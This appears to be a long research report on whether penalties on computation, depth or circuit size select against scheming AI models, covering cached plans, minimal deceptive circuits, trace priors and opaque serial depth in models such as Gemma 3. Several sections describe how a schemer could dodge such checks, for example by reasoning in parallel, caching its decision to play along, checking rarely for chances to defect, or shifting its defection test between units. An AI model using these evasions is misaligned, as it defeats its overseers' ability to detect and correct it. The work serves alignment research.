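The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so no mixture of penalties on length and time favors it. The simple deceptive program is slower than the honest one, but it is shorter if the trainers' goal takes more bits to write down than the simplest goal. In that case, a learning process favors the simple deceptive program only if it penalizes the extra length of storing the trainers' goal more than the extra time of rederiving it on every input.

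The essay argues for storage on the grounds that rederiving a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates. It also cites chess programs, where a few years of improvement in rules of thumb are worth an exponential increase in computing power. The author admits that the intuition is vague.

Levin's measure penalizes an extra bit of length as much as a doubling of the running time, and this favors the simple deceptive program. If rederiving the trainers' goal adds 5% to the running time, the penalty is only 0.07 bits, so the deceptive program scores better even if its goal is only one bit shorter. If its goal is 20 bits shorter, rederiving would have to take about a million times as long as the task itself before the honest program scored better. Schmidhuber's prior counts each bit of length twice, which favors the deceptive program even more. To disfavor the simple deceptive program,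 a speed prior has to penalize time far more steeply than either of these.

In the comments, one reader argued that a competent optimizer would spend almost no extra time working out the trainers' goal, since most of that work is part of the search anyway. The author replied that an honest program could then do the same. It would store only the aim of finding out what its environment rewards and doing that, which is simpler than storing some other aim and taking the same steps to serve it. The reader objected that "I want X" is shorter even in English than "I want to figure out what the environment wants". The two sentences suggest that the difference may be small, but length in English is no guide to how many weights each aim would take up in a network.

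### A comparison with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An honest model does a task with 1,000 operations and a depth of 40, and three schemers do it equally well. The rederiving schemer works out its plan before it starts the task, in ten steps of five operations each. The checking schemer uses 50 operations in parallel with the task to look for an opportunity to defect, and one more at the end to choose between its two responses. The remembering schemer has stored the conclusion that it should play along, and retrieves it with two operations in parallel with the task.

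The last two columns show what a logarithmic price like Levin's would charge each schemer in addition to what it charges the honest model.

| Model | Operations | Depth | Fits under a depth cap of 48 | Price on operations (bits) | Price on depth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 40 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Rederiving schemer | 1,050 | 50 | No | 0.070 | 0.322 |
| Checking schemer | 1,051 | 41 | Yes | 0.072 | 0.036 |
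| Remembering schemer | 1,002 | 40 | Yes | 0.003 | 0 |

A depth cap of 48 excludes only the rederiving schemer. A penalty on operations is almost the same for the rederiving and the checking schemer, while a penalty on depth is nine times as large for the rederiving schemer as for the checking one. The remembering schemer is barely penalized under any of these rules.

A cap on serial depth also has to fall between 40 and 49 steps. At 50 or more it excludes no models, and below 40 it excludes the honest model too. The useful range for a cap on operations is proportionally narrower, from 1,000 to 1,049 for the rederiving schemer. To set that cap, a developer would have to know to within 5% how much computation the honest solution needs, without having an honest model to measure.

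Logarithmic penalties are tiny here because scheming adds few operations relative to the task. Halving a model's weight for every additional operation would penalize scheming by 50 bits in the rederiving schemer, 51 in the checking schemer and two in the remembering schemer, but it would also penalize the honest model by 1,000 bits for doing the task. This would strongly favor simplifications that save operations but reduce accuracy, so the developer would probably get a worse model.

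Excluding the rederiving schemer may still leave solutions other than the honest model. The rederiving schemer could give up two levels of its work on the task and score slightly lower. Training could also produce a schemer that does its extra reasoning in parallel or retrieves its conclusions from storage. Transformers that can't fit a step-by-step solution into their layers often learn a parallel one, and a deceptive model might do the same.

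### Storing the conclusion

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger raises the objection that a deceptive model might store its idea of what the trainers want. It would then be penalized only for the time it takes to look up that goal, rather than the time it takes to rediscover it on every input. He adds that nobody knows whether the honest model's gain in speed outweighs its extra description length, and that a fast model might contain an internal search that produces deception anyway.

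The main reply to the caching objection is that storage uses parameters. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that a cached conclusion begins to take up the same sort of space in the parameters as a stored goal. A schemer that stores what the trainers want therefore loses the advantage of a short goal and becomes much like the fast deceptive program, which is longer than the honest one. If it doesn't store this information, it has to spend time working it out.

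This reply is weaker if the schemer caches only the decision to do well in training. That decision is short, and the model can still work out what doing well involves on each input, as a sycophant does. Such a schemer saves most of the time needed to justify its behavior and stores hardly anything to do so. It would be longer than a sycophant because it also has to store its own goal and perhaps the connection between that goal and the cached decision. It could still be shorter than a saint, which has to store the trainers' goal in full.

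Carlsmith also suggests that gradient descent might fix the cached conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. If that conclusion, to do well in training, already produces good behavior, the original goal no longer contributes to the score. The model would then pursue a high score for its own sake, which could keep it from becoming a schemer, although it would still not share its trainers' aims.

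A model that keeps notes outside its weights from one training episode to the next can work out its plan once and use it in every later episode. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that all of training then amounts to one long episode, and that the computation for the plan is spread so thinly that a speed prior may have no effect. It recommends that developers avoid memory across episodes. Carlsmith thinks that a conclusion in a memory bank would still resemble one in the parameters and count as added complexity, but he allows that the two may differ in important ways. One difference is that weight decay and competition for weights act on parameters but have no direct effect on an external file.

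### Whether extra reasoning also takes up weights

So far, this report has treated the honest model as faster and the deceptive model as shorter. Quintin Pope, whose argument about arranging parallel circuits in a network also favors shallow solutions, thinks the deceptive model would be both slower and more complex, because any additional computation needs circuits to carry it out, and those circuits constrain the network's parameters. On this view, a schemer that forms a goal, reasons from it to the need to do well in training, and then does well needs more specific parameter settings than a network that only does well.

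Pope compares the schemer to an image generator that draws llamas in its early layers and deletes them before drawing what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but that doesn't make such generators common. Far more networks have early layers that do nothing in particular, because drawing any llama constrains the weights. In the same way, the large number of possible goals for a schemer doesn't show that schemers are common among the networks that fit the data.

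Hubinger replied that this leaves out what the schemer saves. An honest model has to store either a specification of what counts as doing well in training, if it is a sycophant, or the trainers' actual aims, if it is a saint. A schemer can instead store almost any long-term goal and work out what counts as doing well in training, using knowledge and planning ability that every capable model needs.

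Hubinger had made a similar point in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, when a listener suggested that a schemer must be more complex because it has to model the training process as well as its own goal. He distinguished between a network's weights and its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while running. A schemer works out what the trainers want each time, which takes extra computation, but this knowledge exists only in the activations and takes up no weights of its own.

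Whether a schemer can reuse its planning ability depends on the architecture, which Hubinger doesn't address in the reply. If a schemer has to work out its plan before starting a task that also needs planning, a standard transformer needs planning circuits in both its early and later layers. The second copy means that serial reasoning increases description length as well as depth, so Pope's objection has some force. Hubinger's reply fits much better for a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, or reasons in text over many passes, because that model can use one set of planning circuits for both purposes.

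Pope's objection applies to the checking schemer even if its check runs in parallel and adds no depth, because the check needs its own neurons and attention heads, whose weights other tasks could have used. How much this counts against the schemer depends on how much the check shares with those other tasks. A model that has to understand people and judge whether a message is genuine for its ordinary work already has most of what it needs to recognize a trap.

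### The most computation or the average

A penalty can apply to the maximum computation a model uses on any input, or to the average over many inputs. The difference matters for deception because a schemer can choose when to do its extra reasoning.

Suppose a model sees ten inputs. An honest model needs a depth of 10 on each of the nine easy inputs and 40 on the hard one, so its maximum depth is 40 and its average is 13. A schemer that adds ten levels of its own reasoning on the easy inputs and none on the hard one has the same maximum, but its average is 22. A penalty on maximum depth therefore treats the two models equally, while a penalty on average depth penalizes the schemer more, because its average is nearly 70% higher.

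Likewise, a depth cap works against deception only on inputs that need nearly all of the allowed depth. The cap of 48 excluded the rederiving schemer because the task needed 40 levels. On an input that needs only 20, the same schemer would use 30 and fit under the cap.

A standard transformer's average depth within a forward pass always equals its maximum, so a developer can't penalize one without the other. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes such a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation it can perform between readable tokens, as proportional to its number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise define opaque serial depth by the longest chain anywhere in the computation. A limit on it would restrict a model's longest chain of computation, but wouldn't discourage a schemer from using spare layers on easy questions.

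To penalize the average, a developer needs a model that can stop at different points. Chain of thought makes this possible, and Hubinger suggests that it could act as an average-case speed prior if training rewards the shortest sufficient reasoning for each input. He considers such a prior one of the plausible solutions to the problem. Scheming would be unnecessary work on easy inputs, but he expects that deception may still be the easiest approach on hard inputs that require a lot of complicated reasoning anyway, so the model might scheme on some inputs and not on others.

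This penalty counts written tokens, and each token comes from a complete forward pass. A schemer that does its extra reasoning within those passes, using layers that would run anyway, writes no extra tokens and so incurs no extra penalty. Hubinger gives a related warning that, by default, each forward pass can still be deceptive no matter how the written reasoning looks.

A schemer can also reduce its average computation by checking less often. If a check takes 50 operations and the model makes it on one input in a hundred, it adds an average of half an operation per input. Carlsmith says the check has to be frequent and accurate enough to catch a real opportunity, which limits how rarely a schemer can check. If opportunities last for days, it can still check rarely.

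Hubinger responds to the double-descent results by arguing that developers can still penalize depth, but this works only if they penalize maximum depth. He acknowledges that it means giving up circuit size and the average number of Turing machine steps as measures of speed. The speed priors that are easiest to reconcile with good performance are therefore also the easiest for a schemer to avoid, by working in parallel or using spare capacity on easy inputs.

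### How large the penalty would have to be

A speed prior could penalize a schemer's extra reasoning and still not prevent scheming, if scheming has a larger advantage elsewhere. Hubinger emphasizes that a schemer can have a simple goal. A saint has to store everything the trainers want, so its description grows as their wishes become more complicated, while a schemer's goal can stay just as short. He expects this advantage to outweigh the speed penalty eventually. He also expects developers to favor speed less, since larger models do better partly because they can use more computation. He doesn't know how large the schemer's advantage is. If it is 10 bits, he thinks a modest change to training might overcome it, while 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training.

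Carlsmith thinks the schemer's disadvantage in speed is probably larger than its advantage in simplicity. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty in its knowledge of the world, so its goal only has to point to them. He estimates that pointing to them takes at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion, or 0.0001%, and mentions other estimates of around 100 parameters. To estimate how much computation scheming uses, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, and the model doesn't start pursuing a high score until it has decided, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He thinks it would be strange if saving 0.0001% of the parameters outweighed that.

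The 0.1% is a share of the network's depth. It equals the share of total computation only if the rest of the network does nothing useful during those ten steps. If the reasoning takes up a thousandth of the network's width while the remaining neurons work on the task, scheming uses 0.0001% of the operations, the same percentage as Carlsmith's estimate for the parameters. Carlsmith mentions parallel reasoning as a reason for caution and calls the calculation hazy. Comparing the two costs also requires a way to weigh parameters against computation, which the two percentages don't provide.

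The estimate leaves out the check and early undermining, which Carlsmith expects to be more demanding than the decision. It could also be too low for a transformer, because it allows ten serial steps per layer. If each step of a plan needed the results of an earlier layer, ten steps would take ten of the 1,000 layers, or 1% of the depth.

Training may or may not respond to differences of this size. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the freedom that training leaves a model, and thinks that the costs and benefits of scheming could both be negligible next to the effects of other choices, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning or how early the developer stops training. In a larger network, a plan of the same length takes up an even smaller share of the depth.

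How much extra reasoning scheming takes also depends on how capable the overseers are. Carlsmith finds playing a deceptive role in the party game Werewolf much harder than playing a villager, because the deceiver has to invent a story and keep it consistent. But he adds that an adult playing against children can do it easily. If models become much more capable than the people and systems overseeing them, the extra reasoning will be a smaller share of what they compute, whether measured in operations or in depth.

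## What the cheapest solution looks like: memorized answers and internal search

If a mild speed penalty leaves room for scheming, a developer could try a much stronger one. Training would then select whichever solution handles the training tasks with the lowest penalty. That might be a table of memorized answers, or a search that looks for a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) every time the model runs, rather than an honest model that works through each task. Which solution it is depends on whether the developer penalizes depth or size.

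### Memorized answers

The lookup tables described earlier store an answer for every possible input. To pass training, a table only needs answers for the training inputs, so it can be far smaller. Suppose training uses a million random inputs with yes-or-no answers. The first 40 bits are usually enough to tell them apart, so a circuit can find the right answer in about 40 rounds, however long the inputs are. It needs one selector for each point where two stored inputs differ. That is about a million selectors, or three million gates.

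This table needs far less total computation and far less serial depth than a language model's forward pass. With a trillion training inputs, the table grows to three trillion gates but only to 80 rounds, or about 160 levels. Under a penalty on size, an algorithm whose size doesn't grow with the number of examples therefore eventually beats the table. Under a penalty on depth, more data barely increases the table's penalty, and the table still beats any algorithm that needs a chain of more than 160 steps. A penalty on a program's running time has the same weakness, because a program reads only the table entry it needs.

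Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that speed priors also favor programs with unrolled loops. A loop repeats a block of instructions and checks after each pass whether to continue. An unrolled program skips these checks by containing as many copies of the block as training ever requires, but it fails on any input that needs more passes.

A loop that runs four times on every training input might take eight steps per pass, three of which only keep count and decide whether to repeat. Unrolling it, by writing out the other five steps four times, cuts the running time from 32 steps to 20 but, at eight bits per instruction, lengthens the program from 64 bits to 160. The time saved is worth only 0.68 bits under Levin's measure, so the loop still scores better. The time penalty would have to be about 140 times as steep to favor unrolling.

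A penalty that works against deception may have to be steeper than that. If a schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter than the honest model's, and the schemer spends 5% more time working out what the trainers want, the penalty on time has to be about 280 times as steep as Levin's to favor the honest model. That is more than enough to favor unrolling the loop. These numbers are invented, but the conflict is general, because the honest model and the unrolled loop are both longer programs that save a little time.

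Circuits have no loops, so a circuit repeats a block by containing several copies of it, and the penalty only affects the number of copies. A size penalty removes every copy that training doesn't need, while a depth penalty removes the extra copies only if they lie on the circuit's longest path.

### Spheres that meet only their neighbors

To illustrate the problem, Hubinger imagines perfect spheres bouncing around in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with close neighbors. A simplicity prior should favor one general rule for any two spheres, because restricting the rule to neighbors would make it longer. A speed prior should favor checking only for collisions between neighbors, which saves time in training but fails once the spheres start to mix.

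With 1,000 spheres, there are 499,500 pairs to check. If each sphere can collide with only ten neighbors, there are about 5,000. Total computation falls by a factor of about 100, but depth falls much less, because a circuit can check all the pairs at once. Combining the results for one sphere takes ten rounds if it has 999 possible partners and four if it has ten. A penalty on total computation therefore strongly favors checking only neighbors, while a penalty on depth favors it only slightly.

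Hubinger replies that a model trained under a penalty on circuit size should still handle collisions at new positions within a local region. This is plausible because a formula that works at any position takes fewer gates than a long list of the positions seen in training. He also expects such a model to learn the whole problem if the training data include enough mixing. He doubts that a pure simplicity prior is a fair comparison, since nobody can implement one competitively.

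Hubinger has a related worry about physics. The equations of the Standard Model fit on a single page but are hard to simulate, and nature doesn't seem to follow any of the known approximations that would make the calculation faster. A speed prior would therefore be bad at predicting fundamental physics. He thinks it might do better with things like people, whose brains evolved under pressure to work quickly.

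### The smallest network that fits

A strong penalty on size would select the smallest network that fits the training data. In double descent, networks of that size perform worst on new data.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, illustrate the cause with a classical result about linear regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs to noisy data. When there are as many weights as examples, only one setting fits the data exactly, and it has to reproduce all the noise. This takes very large weights in directions that the examples barely constrain. With more weights than examples, many settings fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. If there are n examples, p weights and noise of variance σ², the extra error near the peak is about

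σ² / |p/n − 1|

With 10% more weights than examples, the noise adds about ten times its own variance to the test error, and with 1% more, about a hundred times. Without noise, this peak disappears. If networks behave similarly, choosing the smallest network that fits the training data is most harmful when those data contain many errors.

The commenter who objected that double-descent experiments vary only the width was right about the best-known ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) still demonstrates the effect by widening every layer of an image classifier. But *DSD²* (2023) found a version of it in networks pruned by removing weights after training. The effect became clearer both when the researchers added layers and when they widened them, and they suspect that the number of parameters matters more than the arrangement.

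Depth behaved differently in other experiments. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020), the error of large image classifiers on new data fell as the researchers added layers, then rose again. If this holds more widely, a moderate penalty on depth could improve performance, and Hubinger was right to concede that double descent doesn't count against such a penalty.

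A developer could also penalize the size of the solution inside a large network instead of choosing a small network. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, networks well past the double descent peak can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the data equally well. Hubinger's argument doesn't apply to this penalty, but a developer who enforces it by pruning might encounter the version of double descent that *DSD²* describes.

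### Width against depth for the same budget

Hubinger uses scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data, to argue that the ratio of width to depth hardly matters. Recent experimental results conflict with this claim and with each other.

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) argues that width should grow much faster than depth. Fahim and Karim trained 30 language models with up to about seven billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 64 layers had a loss of 2.417, while one with 32 wider layers reached 2.298. They attribute the deeper model's higher loss to weak gradients in the early layers of deep networks. By their formula, a model with ten times as many parameters should have about 1.4 times the depth and 2.7 times the width.

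Sun and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They trained 152 shapes of language model at 12 sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, and fitted a formula in which the best depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters should be 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide.

Neither result is strong. Fahim and Karim trained each model once, with the same random seed. They also give two parameter counts for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion, so it may have been smaller or larger than the model they compared it with. Sun and colleagues trained several copies of some models, but their largest has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Fahim and Karim's. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that developers often increase width and depth in proportion, which here would multiply both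 by about 2.2, and that existing theory can't show this is the best use of computation.

If Fahim and Karim are right, a developer can penalize depth without losing much performance, even in large models. But if the trend that Sun and colleagues found continues, the best depth for a model with 50 billion parameters is about 24 times that for one with 50 million, and a fixed limit on depth hurts performance more as models grow.

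### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

A strong penalty on size might select an algorithm instead of a lookup table if the training data are varied enough. In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for an optimizer that solves the problem only because this serves its own goals. He suspected not, because if a circuit reasons its way to the conclusion that it should perform well, a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion.

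This is the speed argument against deception in its purest form. Only the circuit's size counts, and the penalty is strong enough to find the exact minimum. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that Christiano's conjecture is probably false, because the smallest circuit may contain a search that finds deceptive policies. The argument has six steps:

1. Take a family of tasks, such as classifying an image after seeing a set of labeled examples. Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process.
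2. Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score across the family works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it.
3. Assume that for one task in the family, this search returns a deceptive policy.
4. Combine the tasks into a single large one. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there with the same rewards.
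5. A circuit's score on the large task is its average score across the family, so the smallest circuit for the family is also the smallest for the large task.
6. Some episodes start in the task from step 3, where the circuit runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive.

A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no facts about deception or search. Any property that the smallest circuit for a family has on one of its tasks carries over to the combined task in the same way. The proof therefore shows only that combining tasks makes no difference, and the conclusion depends on the assumptions in steps 2 and 3. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it, and said he included the story about search to make the assumptions plausible.

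The case for step 3 is that the fastest search usually doesn't find the fastest policy. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidate policies on 100 examples each and then runs the winner once. Testing takes 100,000 runs and the answer takes only one, so looking for a slightly faster winner wastes time. It is faster overall to stop at the first policy that works well enough. Hubinger expects that policy to be simple, because simple programs are the easiest to specify and so the easiest to reach. He also expects simple, powerful policies to have simple goals, few of which match what the trainers want.

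### Storing the results of the search

Shah questioned step 2. The argument that the smallest circuit contains no unnecessary reasoning about deception also implies that it contains no unnecessary search. A circuit could instead store the policy the search would have found. If there are several tasks, it could identify the current one and use the policy for that task. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if someone could find it.

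Hubinger replied that some families of tasks are too large for this. For example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. In a footnote to the essay, he accepts that the smallest circuit will probably be a lookup table if there are few tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the table gets larger, while a learning algorithm needs the same amount of computation for each task, so the algorithm eventually becomes the smaller circuit.

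Whether search or storing policies takes fewer gates depends on the number of tasks. Suppose every policy takes a million gates. The search above takes about 100 billion gates, because it runs a policy 100,000 times. Storing one policy per task takes about as many gates as the search for 100,000 tasks, and ten times as many for a million tasks.

If a speed prior penalizes a program's running time but not its length, it always favors storing the policies in this example, because a program, unlike a circuit, runs only the policy it needs. Shah's objection is therefore stronger against a prior on running time than against the circuits in Hubinger's proof.

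Shah accepted that a table can't handle an infinite family, but he expected the fastest solution to combine good rules of thumb that solve the tasks directly. He sees learning as what you do when you don't know enough to write those rules down. If the tasks have much in common, their stored policies can share gates, and it could take far more than 100,000 tasks before search needs fewer gates. The essay gives no example of a family for which search is provably the smallest solution, so step 2 remains an assumption.

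### Searching in parallel

Hubinger's argument concerns the number of gates. The following analysis extends it to circuits with the smallest possible depth.

Testing candidates adds little depth because a circuit can test them all at once. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each with a depth of 50, and 100 test examples. The circuit can run every policy on the test examples and the real input at the same time. It then needs seven rounds to add up each policy's scores and ten to pick the best policy. The search adds only 17 rounds to the depth of a single policy, although it takes 100,000 times as many gates.

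Selecting one of a million stored policies adds 20 rounds. Search still takes fewer rounds, but the gap is now three rounds instead of a factor of ten. Each round takes several levels of gates, and the exact number could easily make search the deeper of the two. A penalty on depth therefore gives little reason to expect the best circuit to search, which removes most of the support for step 2.

The rest of the proof still works with depth in place of size, except that many circuits will tie for the smallest depth. The proof can then show at most that one of them is deceptive. This doesn't require a search, because any circuit can do a schemer's extra reasoning in gates that lie off its longest path.

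A depth penalty can also favor a parallel search where a size penalty would strongly favor a sequential one. Suppose a policy has 20 yes-or-no settings and the circuit can judge each one separately. A sequential search settles one setting at a time, testing both options in parallel, for a total of 40 tests. If each test has a depth of 50, the whole search has a depth of about 1,000. A parallel search tests all 1,048,576 combinations at once and has a depth of about 70.

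A depth penalty can also constrain a single candidate more than a size penalty does. If one of the 1,000 candidates doubles in size, the circuit grows by only 0.1%. If a candidate becomes ten levels deeper than all the others, the whole circuit becomes ten levels deeper. A depth penalty therefore limits the depth of every policy the search considers, but each policy can be as deep as the deepest one without increasing the penalty.

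### Making the inner search inherit the penalty

A developer who penalizes computation wants any search inside the model to apply the same penalty to the policies it finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts to solve it by the researcher James Lucassen.

Lucassen first used a simple model of search called dovetailing, in which a program runs many candidates in turn, a few steps each, and keeps adding new ones. Adding candidates quickly favors fast policies, while running each one for longer favors short policies. He looked for a balance at which the lowest-penalty search would apply the same penalty to its own candidates, but the results varied too erratically for him to find one.

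Lucassen then considered tree-shaped circuits, where each gate can send its result to only one other gate. Parts of a tree share no gates, so replacing one part with a smaller equivalent always shrinks the whole. Every part of the smallest tree, including a policy for a subtask, is therefore as small as possible. But a tree has to recompute any result it uses more than once. Computing the parity after every bit of an eight-bit string takes seven gates in an ordinary circuit and 28 in a tree. Lucassen considered trees too restrictive for interesting problems.

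Turning a circuit into a tree adds no depth, because copying a gate doesn't make any chain longer. But the replacement argument fails for depth, since replacing a part with a shallower one reduces the depth of the whole only if that part lies on the longest path.

A third idea was to let the model decide whether to answer directly or write out a learning algorithm, which the developer could then inspect and penalize. This requires breaking tasks into subtasks, which nobody knows how to do in general.

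*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* proposes penalizing only the steps used by the policy that produces the final answer. Suppose a model tries 20 policies over 2,000 steps and accepts the last one, which took 100 steps. The developer trains copies of the model on the same input with slightly less time, rewarding them for the best answer that differs from the original. As the time limit falls, a copy should eventually run out of time for the last policy and return an earlier result instead. From the time limit at which the answer changes, the developer learns that the last policy took 100 steps, and penalizes only those.

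The author describes the proposal as a theoretical possibility. In this example, it needs up to eight additional training runs each time the developer computes the loss. It also works poorly if the model runs several policies at once, because cutting the time then affects all of them. A depth penalty encourages this kind of parallel search.

Even if a penalty reached the inner search, training might not find the smallest circuit. The review cites a 2020 result by the computer scientist Rahul Santhanam, which shows that if a certain conjecture about pseudorandomness is true, a method that could efficiently find the smallest circuit for any problem would break the assumptions behind private-key cryptography. We should therefore expect training to find small circuits, but not always the smallest. The smallest deceptive circuit may be only slightly larger than the smallest honest one, as with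 the remembering schemer in the invented comparison above.

### Penalizing parts that never vary

A schemer's test for whether to defect gives the same result, "not yet", throughout training. *Training Trace Priors* proposes using this constant result to detect the test. The developer records the output of every gate on many training inputs and penalizes circuits with gates whose output almost never changes. In the version its author prefers, each gate should output 0 at least q times and 1 at least q times in the last N runs, where q is much smaller than N. An earlier version favored gates that output each value half the time, but this would penalize an image classifier for having a separate part that recognizes dogs if its training data contained few dogs.

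A trace prior targets the part of scheming that a speed penalty barely affects. In the same comparison, the schemer that checked for opportunities incurred a logarithmic penalty of less than 0.1 bits on either operations or depth. The gate that signals an opportunity would stand out under a trace prior because it never does so in training, as would reasoning that reaches the same conclusion on every input. A circuit could avoid the penalty on that reasoning by storing the conclusion, so the prior would favor schemers that store their plan instead of rederiving it.

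The prior doesn't limit size or depth. It allows a chain of a million gates as long as each gate's output varies during training, so a model can do very long serial reasoning that depends on its input. The prior is therefore proposed as an addition to another one, such as a preference for simple circuits. Without that second prior, its weights would not have a finite sum.

One commenter described a way to evade the half-and-half version. A network could contain a mirror image of itself, in which every neuron does the opposite, and choose at random which half to use. Every neuron would then be active half the time, whatever the network computes. The author replied that this doubles the size of the circuit, which a penalty on circuit complexity would discourage. A depth penalty would not discourage it, because the two halves run in parallel.

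The author worries more about models that move the test around. A network might learn to run programs in an internal language, using a series of identical units that each carry out one instruction. If a loop takes longer on some inputs than on others, the instructions after it shift to later units. A given unit might then run the test on one input and ordinary work on another, so all its gates vary. This could take only a few extra gates, and the author thinks current trace priors provide only a few bits of pressure against deception. But such a network carries out its instructions one after another, so a penalty on depth would discourage it even though a trace prior doesn't.

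## Serial and parallel reasoning inside current language models

Developers have to measure a language model's depth before they can limit or penalize it. Counting layers is an ambiguous measure, because a normalization step could be its own layer or part of another, and an attention layer does more sequential work than a plain linear one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count levels of two-input gates. They include only the computation between readable tokens, because people can check the reasoning a model writes down but can't follow most of what happens inside a forward pass.

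### The longest chain nobody can read

Opaque serial depth treats a model's whole answer as one large circuit in which each forward pass feeds its token into the next. The analyst marks the readable points in this circuit, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. Each token is then a function of the tokens before it, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest of these functions. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs a very long chain of computation, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single forward pass.

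Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network as built. Their algorithm traces the computation backward from a readable point, stopping at other readable points. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to the largest total among its inputs. Adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n levels, rounded up. In their tiny network with a depth of nine, the first hidden layer takes two levels, one for a multiplication and one for the activation function. The second takes four because it also adds four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output takes three, one for a multiplication and two for addition.

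They did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and wrote a program that does it automatically. In the table, T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Depth by hand | Depth at maximum length | Depth from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
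| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth grows even more slowly with the length of the text. Doubling the text at least doubles the number of operations in a forward pass, but it adds only eight levels to the depth of the 1B model, or about 0.2%.

The program's results are about 28% too high because it misses some ways to reduce depth. For example, it counts five levels for multiplying six numbers by their weights, adding the products and then adding a constant. Adding the constant along with the products takes only four, since adding seven numbers takes as many rounds as adding six. But the program takes seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours.

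Brown-Cohen and colleagues also tried the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and runs only a few of them for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters but used only about 11 billion for each token. They measured a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token, and they conclude the design probably reduces depth. The comparison is rough, because their model has only 28 layers and they measured it on a text of 512 tokens. Still, it has nearly eight times the parameters of Gemma 3 12B and less than half the depth, while doing about as much computation per token, so description length, total computation and depth can all vary separately.

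### Redwood Research's version

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wants companies to publish such figures. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood, changes the definition in two ways.

The first difference is in the gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 gates, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed any polynomial number. One gate can now multiply two values by their weights, add the products and apply the activation function. This reduces the calculated depth of Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 levels to 1,954. A depth figure means little without its definition of a gate. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

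The second change concerns what counts as readable. During its initial training on text, code or other human media, the model must have learned to produce human-understandable output at that point. Nearly all the tokens it uses there must come from that training, and the developers must not have changed the model so that it treats them as some other kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't affect the measure, even if it turns the written reasoning into gibberish. A company can therefore work out a model's depth before training it, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text.

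For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per position and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the exact calculation. A model with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 5,248. Doubling its width raises the depth to 5,504, or 5% more, while roughly quadrupling the weights and the work per token. Doubling its layers raises the depth to 10,496 while only doubling the work.

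Developers have mostly spent their growing budgets on width and more training text. Redwood's paper finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of their active parameters. If training computation keeps increasing fivefold each year and developers follow the usual rule for dividing it between model size and data, active parameters will grow about 2.2-fold per year and depth about 1.22-fold. After four years, a forward pass would do 25 times as much computation per token with a little over twice the depth. Small-scale experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that the best number of layers grows faster, as active parameters to the power of 0.46 rather than about 0.25. Depth would then grow about 1.45-fold per year, still much more slowly than total computation.

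No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's measure, and its researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The measure is hard to interpret for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest models. Each of its 61 layers runs two repeated normalization procedures that add about 100 levels each, or 12,200 in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't contain any reasoning, and Redwood calls the high figure a flaw in its definition. Ignoring these procedures shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because ordinary operations run alongside them.

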